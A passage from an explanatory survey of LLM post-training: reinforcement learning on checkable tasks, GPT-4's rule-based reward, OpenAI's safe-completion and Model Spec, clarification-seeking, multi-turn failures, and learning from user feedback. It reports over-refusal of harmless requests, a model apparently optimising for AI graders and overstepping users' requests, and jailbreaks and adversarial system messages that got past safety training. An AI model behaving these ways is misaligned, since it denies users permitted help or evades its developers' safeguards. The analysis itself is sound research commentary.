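The highest mathematics score that any of the researchers' programs got from the pretrained model was 58.4%, and that took a program of 6.2 gigabytes. A 3-billion-parameter model stored at the usual 16 bits per parameter takes up about 6 gigabytes, so the program was about as long as the model. It would be strange to say that a program this long only reached an ability the model already had. These lengths are only upper limits, so a much shorter program may exist, but nobody has produced one.

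Part of the improvement may have a simpler explanation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the developers of both models included training data for these two tests in post-training. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice on those tests rather than from tuning making existing abilities more usable in general.

OpenAI's original argument has also weakened because it relied on tuning being tiny compared with pretraining, and developers now spend much more on tuning than OpenAI did in 2022.

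### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Since 2024, developers have put much of this extra effort into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and do much better on difficult problems than earlier models. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches new abilities or makes the model use existing ones more reliably.

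Part of the difficulty is that a base model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle it could produce any solution if someone let it try long enough. A comparison has to fix the number of tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose the base model solves a certain problem 2% of the time and the trained model solves it 60% of the time. With 100 tries, the base model has an 87% chance of solving it at least once. A researcher who can sample 100 answers and check them against an answer key can therefore say that the base model could already solve the problem, but a student who asks only once will think the trained model has learned something new.

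The way the training works gives the researcher's view some support. In GRPO, the method that Amazon's team used, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Training can therefore only strengthen solutions that the model already finds now and then. The results in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fit this account. The trained models did better than their base models when each had one try, but the base models solved more of the problems when both had many. Training seemed to make the models concentrate on solutions they already preferred and lose some rare ones.

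Training on a few examples can also improve a model's reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues got large gains by training repeatedly on only 400 worked solutions, which seems too few to teach a model mathematics it didn't already largely know.

However, the limit moves as training goes on. A model that becomes reliable at easy problems will start to solve some slightly harder ones occasionally, and training can then make those successes more frequent. After enough rounds, it may solve problems that the base model would almost never have solved. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that a small model trained for much longer than usual on varied tasks solved some problems on which the base model failed however many tries it had.

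Li and colleagues compared models token by token, and their results partly support both views. They took answers written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and checked whether a 1.5-billion-parameter model would have chosen each token given the same preceding text. When the small model was a base model or an ordinary instruction-tuned one, disagreement fell to about 20%, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. The difference in size probably doesn't explain this, because a small reasoning model from the same family disagreed with the large one much less throughout. Between instruction-tuned and base models, by contrast, disagreement falls as the answer goes on and remains low. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is "not as superficial as instruction-following".

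But the models disagreed mostly on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". These tended to come at the beginning of a sentence, where disagreement was around 40%, before dropping to about 15% within a few tokens. Li and colleagues then had the large model write only the first few tokens of sentences and let a weaker model finish them. This kept 86–100% of the large model's performance on four sets of difficult questions, with 30–50% less computation.

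The result suggests that much of reasoning models' advantage lies in deciding what to do next, and that weaker models can often carry out a step once another model has begun it. The difference doesn't seem to be mainly one of mannerisms, since "wait" at the start of a sentence often introduces a check of the line before, and the check can change the answer. The result is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because the large model learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers rather than through reinforcement learning itself.

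Short training runs on a narrow set of problems probably do little more than make existing abilities reliable. The case that training adds new abilities is stronger for long and varied runs. Most public experiments use small open models, and outsiders can't repeat them on the strongest commercial models without access to the base versions.

### Why usable ability is not yet preferred behaviour

A model can have an ability and show it whenever someone asks, yet still behave in a way that people don't want. For example, a tuned model may explain notice periods correctly when asked, but write a tenant's email to her landlord without mentioning them. The model's knowledge is already usable, but the tenant doesn't know to ask for it.

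The human comparisons of InstructGPT already pointed to this difference, since labelers usually preferred it even to GPT-3 with a good prompt.

The complexity of a task depends on its scoring rule, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues used rules that a computer can apply. If answers were scored on whether they suited this tenant, the program would have to include facts such as the terms of her lease and how she gets on with her landlord. These facts would take up very few bytes, but they aren't in any model's weights, so tuning can't bring them out.

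A recent case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026 and describes in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as a model "for your hardest projects". It scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

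People with early access were less satisfied than the scores might suggest. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes three recurring complaints about Astra and Sol, a cheaper model released with it. The models got stuck in unproductive loops, left tasks unfinished, and wrote summaries that were needlessly hard to understand. One tester spent days having a coding project improved, and it ended up performing worse. Testers also praised Astra for spotting problems that other models had missed and for finding unconventional solutions, but they found it harder to get it to do so consistently.

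The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came to a similar view ten days after the release, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He writes that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He suspects that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, and that this leads it to do more than the user asked. Most of the feedback he saw was negative.

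Of these complaints, the confusing summaries are the clearest case of a model that has an ability but doesn't behave as users prefer, since a model that can do the work can presumably also describe it plainly. Stopping early could be a bad habit from training or a real weakness in long tasks, and the coding project that got worse looks more like a lack of ability. The evidence is also informal, because people chose to post their impressions and nobody counted how often the problems occurred. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that the company had made substantial changes in the three to four days before the release, which he believed some reviewers had missed.

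But Sottiaux agreed that ease of use still needed work, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "more work ahead" on making the models "nice to work with".

At least one test of behaviour suggests the opposite. Mowshowitz quotes results from the research firm SemiAnalysis on the GDPx benchmark, where Astra scored 37.6% on what the firm calls alignment, compared with the previous best of 9.3% by Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Patients benefit when their records stay private, even if the person who set the task would also have liked a readable summary.

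## Requests that are ambiguous, incomplete or harmful

InstructGPT usually did what a user asked, even when the result could hurt somebody. Ouyang and colleagues say this is perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. It is also why InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to.

The labelers' priorities largely explain why InstructGPT follows harmful requests. They put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. If a customer asked for a cruel message to a former friend, a labeler following the training instructions would probably rank the cruellest, best-written message highest. Under the evaluation instructions, the same labeler would rank it near the bottom.

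Under the evaluation instructions, a much more helpful answer could be rated above a less helpful one if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes area such as therapy, lending, or medical or legal advice.

Ouyang and colleagues left refusals for later work. Applications carry different risks, so developers would probably want to decide for themselves what a model refuses. A model that learns to refuse may also refuse harmless requests.

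### GPT-4's rule-based reward

Early versions of GPT-4 answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. One version gave an overview of the steps when asked how to make a bomb, and one refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes because smoking is harmful. OpenAI writes that such faults can arise when the instructions to labelers are not specific enough.

OpenAI therefore added training prompts about safety and a further reward from what it calls a rule-based reward model. This is GPT-4 itself, working as a classifier. It reads an answer, sometimes together with the prompt, and sorts the answer according to rules that people have written. For example, the rules might ask whether the answer is

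- a refusal in the style OpenAI wants
- an evasive or rambling refusal
- an answer with disallowed content
- a safe answer that isn't a refusal.

GPT-4 earns the reward for refusing prompts that ask for something harmful, such as advice on committing a crime, and for not refusing prompts from a set that OpenAI knows to be safe. To change which responses earn the reward, OpenAI can edit the rules instead of collecting new comparisons from labelers.

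The method needs both harmful and safe prompts. Suppose the right response earns 1 and the wrong one 0. If every training prompt were harmful, a model that always refused would get a perfect score. If half were harmful and half safe, a model that always refused or always answered would average 0.5, while one that could tell them apart would average 1. If 90% were harmful, a model that always refused would still average 0.9, so the mix affects how strongly training discourages needless refusals. Requests that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly safe are harder to use, because nobody can say in advance which response to reward.

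OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 had responded to 40 out of 100 such requests, GPT-4 would have responded to about 7. On sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, GPT-4 followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often.

These figures measure agreement with OpenAI's policies, and a response can follow the policy and still be of little use to the user. The 29% probably includes some cases where GPT-4 avoided a needless refusal, since medical questions often should be answered. The figures also reflect every difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including the rule-based reward. Users could still get disallowed content from GPT-4 with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

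The later GPT-4 did answer the question about cigarettes. It suggested discount shops, duty-free shops, websites and Native American reservations, but warned about smoking at the beginning and end of its answer.

### Partial help instead of refusal

A needless refusal leaves the user without help, and users are most likely to get one when their ordinary requests resemble dangerous ones. For example, a locked-out tenant who asks how to open her door without a key is asking for the same information a burglar would want.

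For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI replaced much of its refusal training with a method called safe-completion. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training depends too much on how a request sounds. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same electrical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. o3 answered the technical version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Given the technical version, GPT-5 withheld the details but named the relevant safety standards, suggested asking the manufacturer for data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

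OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Previously, the model had to refuse if a prompt seemed to seek advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the decision depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier. The model can therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but no working instructions. If users say outright that they want to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even if it would give other people the same information.

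In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without risky details, and a refusal with a short explanation and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing the task or by offering something else that serves the user's goals and wellbeing. With made-up scores, four answers to a risky request might compare like this:

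| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Because OpenAI multiplied the scores, helpfulness cannot make up for a safety score of zero. If OpenAI had added them instead, the full instructions would have scored 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

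To test safe-completion, Yuan and colleagues trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training, and compared them on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts on safety-related topics. By a model grader's scores, safe-completion made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and kept safety about the same otherwise. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on harmless and unclear requests. On malicious requests, they scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and a reply with only safety education scores 2, so a model could gain a point without helping with the task, which is presumably what OpenAI wanted for malicious requests.

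Outside human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, agreed with the grader when they compared the safe-completion model with the refusal-trained model on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time, with ties in the remaining cases.

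GPT-5's remaining failures were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differed in many other ways, though.

Safe-completion also withholds useful information from honest users. A licensed pyrotechnician, for example, gets fewer usable details from GPT-5 than from o3, because the limits on the answer no longer depend on how innocent the request sounds. Asking why the person wants to know would help only a little, since someone with bad intentions can also claim to be a pyrotechnician.

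*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### System messages and the Model Spec

A system message is text that an application's developer places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it. It can describe the application, set a tone or rule out topics. This gives the model some of the context that InstructGPT's labelers lacked, such as whether a request for insults comes from a tool for testing abuse filters or from a homework app. System messages can also be misused, and OpenAI listed adversarial ones among the jailbreaks that worked on GPT-4.

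The system message and the user may ask for different things. In its public Model Spec, OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave when instructions conflict, in risky situations and by default (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A chain of command determines which instructions apply. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

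Suppose a letting agency runs a chatbot whose system message limits it to questions about the agency's flats. If a tenant asks for help with her tax return, the chatbot should follow the agency's limit and decline. If she asks it to write an email giving notice, she decides what the email says, unless the agency has ruled out such emails.

The chain of command settles conflicts between people, but it doesn't establish what one person meant. The new Spec covers this in a subsection called "consider context carefully", on how earlier conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

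Developers can also train a model to apply written rules. In the method Yuan and colleagues describe, a reasoning model receives a safety-related prompt together with the relevant policy, reasons about the policy and then answers. A judge model filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the prompt, reasoning and answer without the policy, so the tuned model learns to apply rules that aren't in its prompt.

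The Spec is better evidence of what OpenAI wants than of what its models do. Guo and Wolfe call it a "north star" and have published tests of how well models follow it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the October version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

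### Why models guess instead of asking

Labelers marked about 8% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward model dataset as ambiguous. Under the instructions for the final evaluations, asking for clarification counted as helpful only when a prompt was "too confusing". A tenant's request for an email to her landlord is easy to understand but leaves out important details, and a labeler may not notice that they are missing.

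Even a labeler who noticed might prefer a finished email to a question, and InstructGPT's training never included the user's reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that RLHF therefore gives models little reason to seek clarification. They propose rewarding a response for the conversation it leads to:

reward(m) = E[R(h, m, f)],

where h is the conversation so far, m is the model's response, f is a possible continuation, and E stands for an average over many continuations. R scores the whole conversation. It goes up if the user achieves their goal and if a judge model finds the conversation engaging, and down as the conversation gets longer. Real users can't supply thousands of continuations during training, so another language model plays the user for the next few turns.

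In one test, a simulated user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. One response was a complete program that also lower-cased the text and removed common words, which the user had not requested. Another asked which options the user wanted. A judge that looked only at the responses preferred the complete program. When the reward included the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher, because the user's answer led to a correct program.

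Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with this kind of reward. They then tested it on questions about short passages, a task unlike anything in this training. Some of the questions were ambiguous.

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers directly when the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

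CollabLLM asked for clarification far more often than GPT-4o when a question was ambiguous, but it also did so for more than a quarter of the clear questions. It does better than GPT-4o overall only when more than about 38% of requests are ambiguous. If 8% are, GPT-4o does the right thing 89% of the time and CollabLLM 71%. This calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, but an unnecessary question usually does a user less harm than a wrong answer they act on.

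The researchers also had 201 paid participants write a document, each with one of three assistants. With CollabLLM, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model and the work took 10.4% less time. The third assistant was the original model prompted to ask questions, and one participant complained that it asked the same ones "over and over". CollabLLM's users liked that its questions made them think of new things, but at least one had to repeat information. These results are more convincing than the simulations because people did the writing, although they chose from set topics and may have cared less about the result than people writing for themselves.

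### One email, three ways to respond

The tenant's request, "Write a short email telling my landlord I'm moving out at the end of the month," is ambiguous. She might have given notice already and want a friendly reminder, or this email might be her formal notice. A model can guess which one she wants, ask her, or write both versions.

Suppose it takes her one minute to read a draft, one minute to answer a question, and three minutes to explain what is wrong with a draft and read a new one. Her average time in minutes is then:

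| Response | Two readings, one 90% likely | Two equally likely readings | Four equally likely readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the likeliest | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| Ask first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Write every version | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When a request has two possible readings, guessing is quickest if the model can assign one of them a probability above two-thirds. Writing both versions is as quick as asking and doesn't make the user wait for another reply, but it becomes tedious when there are many readings.

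The calculation assumes she notices when a draft is wrong. If her lease requires two months' notice and she doesn't know it, both versions will look fine to her, and the mistake may cost her an extra month's rent. Asking her about the notice period is then worth far more than the minute it takes her to answer. The model could also write the more likely email and add a sentence telling her to check the lease before sending it. This also suits a labeler, because the response contains a finished email.

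### Requirements that arrive over several turns

People often begin with a rough request and add details as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models cope with this. They split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

In one of the problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. In the conversation, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. If the model answers before the user mentions the melting, its answer will be 3 hours, and it will then have to abandon that answer.

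GPT-4.1's results show how large the effect can be:

| Task | Original instruction | Same pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

Across 15 models and six tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the requirements arrived over several turns. When the models got the same requirements in a single list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the requirements explains little of the drop. The conversations also gave the models an advantage, because they could attempt an answer at every turn and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

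Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between that score and its score in worse runs (the 10th percentile) more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but it was much harder to predict whether they would. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still had a gap of about 30 points when the deliberate randomness was removed.

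The models tended to propose full solutions too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own earlier answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their answers were about a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

Real users rarely reveal one fact at a time, as the simulated users did, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable even when the information came in just two turns. The simulated users also stayed on topic and always supplied everything the model needed, which real users may not do, so Laban and colleagues think their results probably understate the problem.

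Repeating the requirements helps somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when the user gave the requirements one at a time, 76.6 when the user also restated them all at the end, and 90.9 when the user gave them all at the start. Someone whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore get better results by starting a new one with every requirement included than by continuing to correct the old one.

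Later work suggests that training can fix much of this. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, call the gap "behavioral rather than capability-bound", since the same model does well when given the same facts all at once. They first trained models on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail, and answers only when it has everything. But the models then tended to wait too long. In the next stage, each model served as its own teacher. One copy saw the whole problem in a single prompt, another saw it over several turns, and training moved the second copy's predictions for the final answer towards the first's.

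On school mathematics over several turns, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 44.7% to 55.6% with the examples alone, and to 71.7% with both stages. The original model scored 71.5% when it got all the information at once. The five models in the study, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, reached 92–100% of their single-prompt performance. Most of them also used about a quarter to a third fewer words, because they stopped writing long answers based on guesses. Telling a model to wait until it had all the information helped little and sometimes made things worse.

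In these conversations, the missing details always arrived, so waiting for them had no downside. Real users sometimes have nothing to add, and a model that keeps asking will annoy them. Chen and colleagues also trained and tested models mainly with users who never changed their minds, although one model did about as well in a small trial where the user gave false figures and later corrected them.

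A different remedy is to have a second model rewrite an unclear conversation as explicit instructions before the assistant sees it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) proposes such a mediator, arguing that larger models alone won't close the gap between what users express and what models understand. The mediator reduces the loss in performance, but it can also misread the user, who may never see the rewritten request.

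Looking up documents before answering doesn't remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models that did this were still less accurate and less reliable when the question came in pieces. Some systems did worse as soon as the question took the form of conversational clues, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it in later turns. The failure isn't inevitable, since at least one model kept nearly all of its single-prompt performance.

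Users can also change what they want. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) sets up conversations in which a simulated user clarifies a requirement, or proposes a change and then accepts or rejects it. If the tenant read her lease halfway through the conversation and moved her leaving date, the model would have to replace the old date with the new one and still keep the email short.

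## Learning from users after release

If the draft of her email is wrong, the tenant may well write back and say so, and unlike a labeler, she doesn't have to guess what she wanted. A developer who logs such replies gets judgments about real requests from the people the model should help. Users also find out things that a labeler can't, because they use the answer. For example, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, mention users who run a model's code and report the error.

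But users write these replies because they want to send an email or fix a program, not to train a model, so the developer has to infer from what they do whether the answer was good.

### What users' reactions reveal

| Reaction | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the user liked the answer | Why |
| The same request in new words | The answer missed something | Which part was wrong |
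| A correction | What was wrong, and sometimes how to fix it | Whether other users would want the change |
| An edit to the answer | Wording the user prefers | Whether the user fixed everything |
| An abandoned conversation | Very little | Whether the user had finished or given up |
| Mouse and eye movements | How far and how long the user read | Whether interest or confusion kept them reading |

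Few people use the rating buttons. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put the share at 1–3% of users, citing a software company's blog, and add that people who leave ratings often have extreme opinions.

Reactions within the conversation are much more common, though estimates depend on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first in about a hundred conversations. In those from WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Praise was rare. A request to label a plot's y-axis counted as negative feedback, because it implies that the plot fell short. But the user may have just moved on to the next step, and *UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting models to individual users, warns that follow-ups can advance a task without criticising the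 answer. In a larger set of about 89,000 WildChat conversations, GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in only 12% and satisfaction in 5%.

### Learning from follow-up messages

A model can often fix its answer after a user complains about it. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this ability to train the model to give the better answer on the first try.

Their log contains the conversation so far (x), the model's answer (y) and the user's next message (o). A program runs the model over the same answer twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message added to the prompt as a hint. Each token of the answer then gets the advantage

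Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)],

where π is the probability that the model gives to token yᵢ. The method needs no labelers, reward model or stronger model.

Suppose the tenant's draft begins "Dear Mr Hall" and she replies that it is too formal because they are friends. If the model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.60 without her reply and 0.20 with it, the advantage is log(0.20/0.60), or −1.10, and training makes the word less likely. The moving date might have a probability of 0.90 in both cases, so its advantage is zero and training does not adjust it. In the researchers' examples, nearly every token had an advantage close to zero when the follow-up was unrelated, such as an arithmetic question.

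They trained on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. These yielded about 50,000 examples, each with a conversation, an answer and a reply. To see how much the selection mattered, they also trained on the same number of random conversations. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
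|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding (Arena-Hard v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but appear on every test when the conversations contain feedback. A 4-billion-parameter version gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Two versions of Olmo 3 gained less than 2 points on any test.

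The improvement doesn't come from copying the logged answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written. When the researchers fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

The same method can adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the tuned model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Language models simulated the user and judged the comparisons, so it is unclear how fast this would work with real people, who are less consistent.

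### Learning from dissatisfaction

Wang and colleagues use complaints to build pairs of answers for DPO. Their method, DRIFT, has four steps:

1. Find answers in the log that left a user dissatisfied, and use them as the rejected answers.
2. Have the current model write a new answer to each request, with the user's complaint and an instruction to improve in the prompt.
3. Train the model with DPO to prefer the new answer.
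4. Repeat with the updated model.

Nobody checks that the new answer is better. If it repeats the mistake, or if the complaint was unfounded, training on the pair may make the model worse. Wang and colleagues assume that this happens too rarely to matter.

Before the first round, they trained the model on 491 logged cases in which a revised answer satisfied a previously dissatisfied user. They then used about 11,000 examples of dissatisfaction. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. WildBench consists of difficult requests from real users. The last column adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

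| Stage | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| After the 491 cases | 49.1 | 42.7 | 42.1 |
| After two rounds of DRIFT | 51.7 | 46.6 | 42.7 |

On AlpacaEval, more than half of the gain comes from the 491 cases, and DRIFT itself adds only 0.6 points to the length-adjusted score. The WildBench result is better evidence for the method.

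DRIFT also did better than two alternatives when each method used about 4,000 examples. It reached 51.1 on WildBench after two rounds, while a method that built both answers in each pair from the model's own output reached 48.9. SPIN, which trains the model to prefer logged answers that had satisfied users over its own answers, fell to 37.9. The logged answers came from older ChatGPT models, so even those that satisfied users may have been worse than what the newer model could write.

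Complaints are more trustworthy than praise for other reasons too. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for going along with an improper request, so rewarding praised answers could make a model easier to jailbreak. Users may also thank an assistant that has failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the attempts that simulated users seemed happy with. On a customer service test where customers couldn't see whether the assistant had completed the task, 80% of the attempts used for training were failures that the customer had thanked the assistant for.

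Wang and colleagues also had the model write its new answers without seeing the complaint. This version did almost as well, which suggests that users helped mainly by identifying bad answers and that their explanations added little.

### Learning from edits

Many people fix a model's draft themselves instead of complaining about it. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that an edit provides three kinds of training data. The edited text can serve as an example answer for supervised fine-tuning. It can also serve as the preferred answer in a DPO pair, with the model's draft as the rejected one. The third kind is the amount of editing, which reinforcement learning could try to reduce.

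The edit distance is the smallest number of words the user would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into her version, divided by the length of the draft. If a tenant changes "I will vacate the flat on 31 May" to "I will leave the flat on 31 July", she replaces two of eight words, so the distance is 0.25. Both replacements count equally, although "leave" is a matter of taste and the wrong month could cost her a lot of money.

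The best way to train on users' edits depends on how thorough the users are. If they fix everything, the edited text is a good one for the model to imitate. When they change only the worst sentence, other flaws remain, and DPO is a better fit because it requires only that the edited text be better than the draft.

Misra and colleagues tested this by using a language model to simulate the user. The simulated user had hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting, and edited summaries and emails by Llama 3.1 8B to suit them. It applied all the preferences in some training sets and only some of them in others. The researchers then measured how much editing the tuned models' drafts needed from a user who applied all the preferences. Lower figures are better, and a figure can exceed 1 when the user adds a lot of text.

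| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three tuned models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

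As expected, imitation hardly helped with summaries when the edits were partial. The last method tries the tuned models on new requests and increasingly picks whichever one needs the least editing. It was never the best method but never did badly, which matters to a developer who can't know in advance how thorough users will be. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning on the amount of editing, and none of the edits came from real people.

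The company behind the programming tool Cursor trains its code-completion model on which suggestions users accept, and needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the next batch of data. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions in total as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

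Cursor also trains Composer, its coding model, on users' reactions. In a live comparison of two versions, 2.28% more of the new version's edits stayed in users' code and 3.13% fewer users sent a dissatisfied follow-up. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may itself have pleased users. Cursor says that the training signal is noisy and that it takes large batches to see progress.

### The dispute over noise

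Liu and colleagues doubt that complaints are a good source of training data. They collected conversations in which users had complained, then used GPT-4o mini to write two new answers to each original request, one after reading the complaint and one from scratch. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 answers of one kind or the other. They did this with conversations from two sources, which gave four comparisons on each test.

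On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, using the complaints in training improved results in three comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, it made results worse in all four. For example, a Mistral model scored 51.7 after training on answers written from scratch and 31.8 after training on answers that took the complaint into account. Liu and colleagues suggest that most WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to look for unstated wishes follows those requests less closely.

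Mistakes in identifying complaints may also have contributed. The researchers used a language model to find the complaints, and in a test on hand-labeled conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any feedback. GPT-4o mini may therefore have rewritten many answers to address complaints that users hadn't made.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and the evaluation is at fault. To build a set of answers with known errors, they had a model insert four kinds of error, one at a time, into answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, which produced 2,000 flawed answers. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. The same model wrote the complaint a user might send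 about each flawed answer. They also collected 1,000 real complaints from public conversations.

A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then revised each flawed answer, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether the revision had fixed the problem:

| | Large model, no complaint | Large model, complaint | Small model, no complaint | Small model, complaint |
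|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | 86% | 96% | 49% | 81% |
| Real complaints | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

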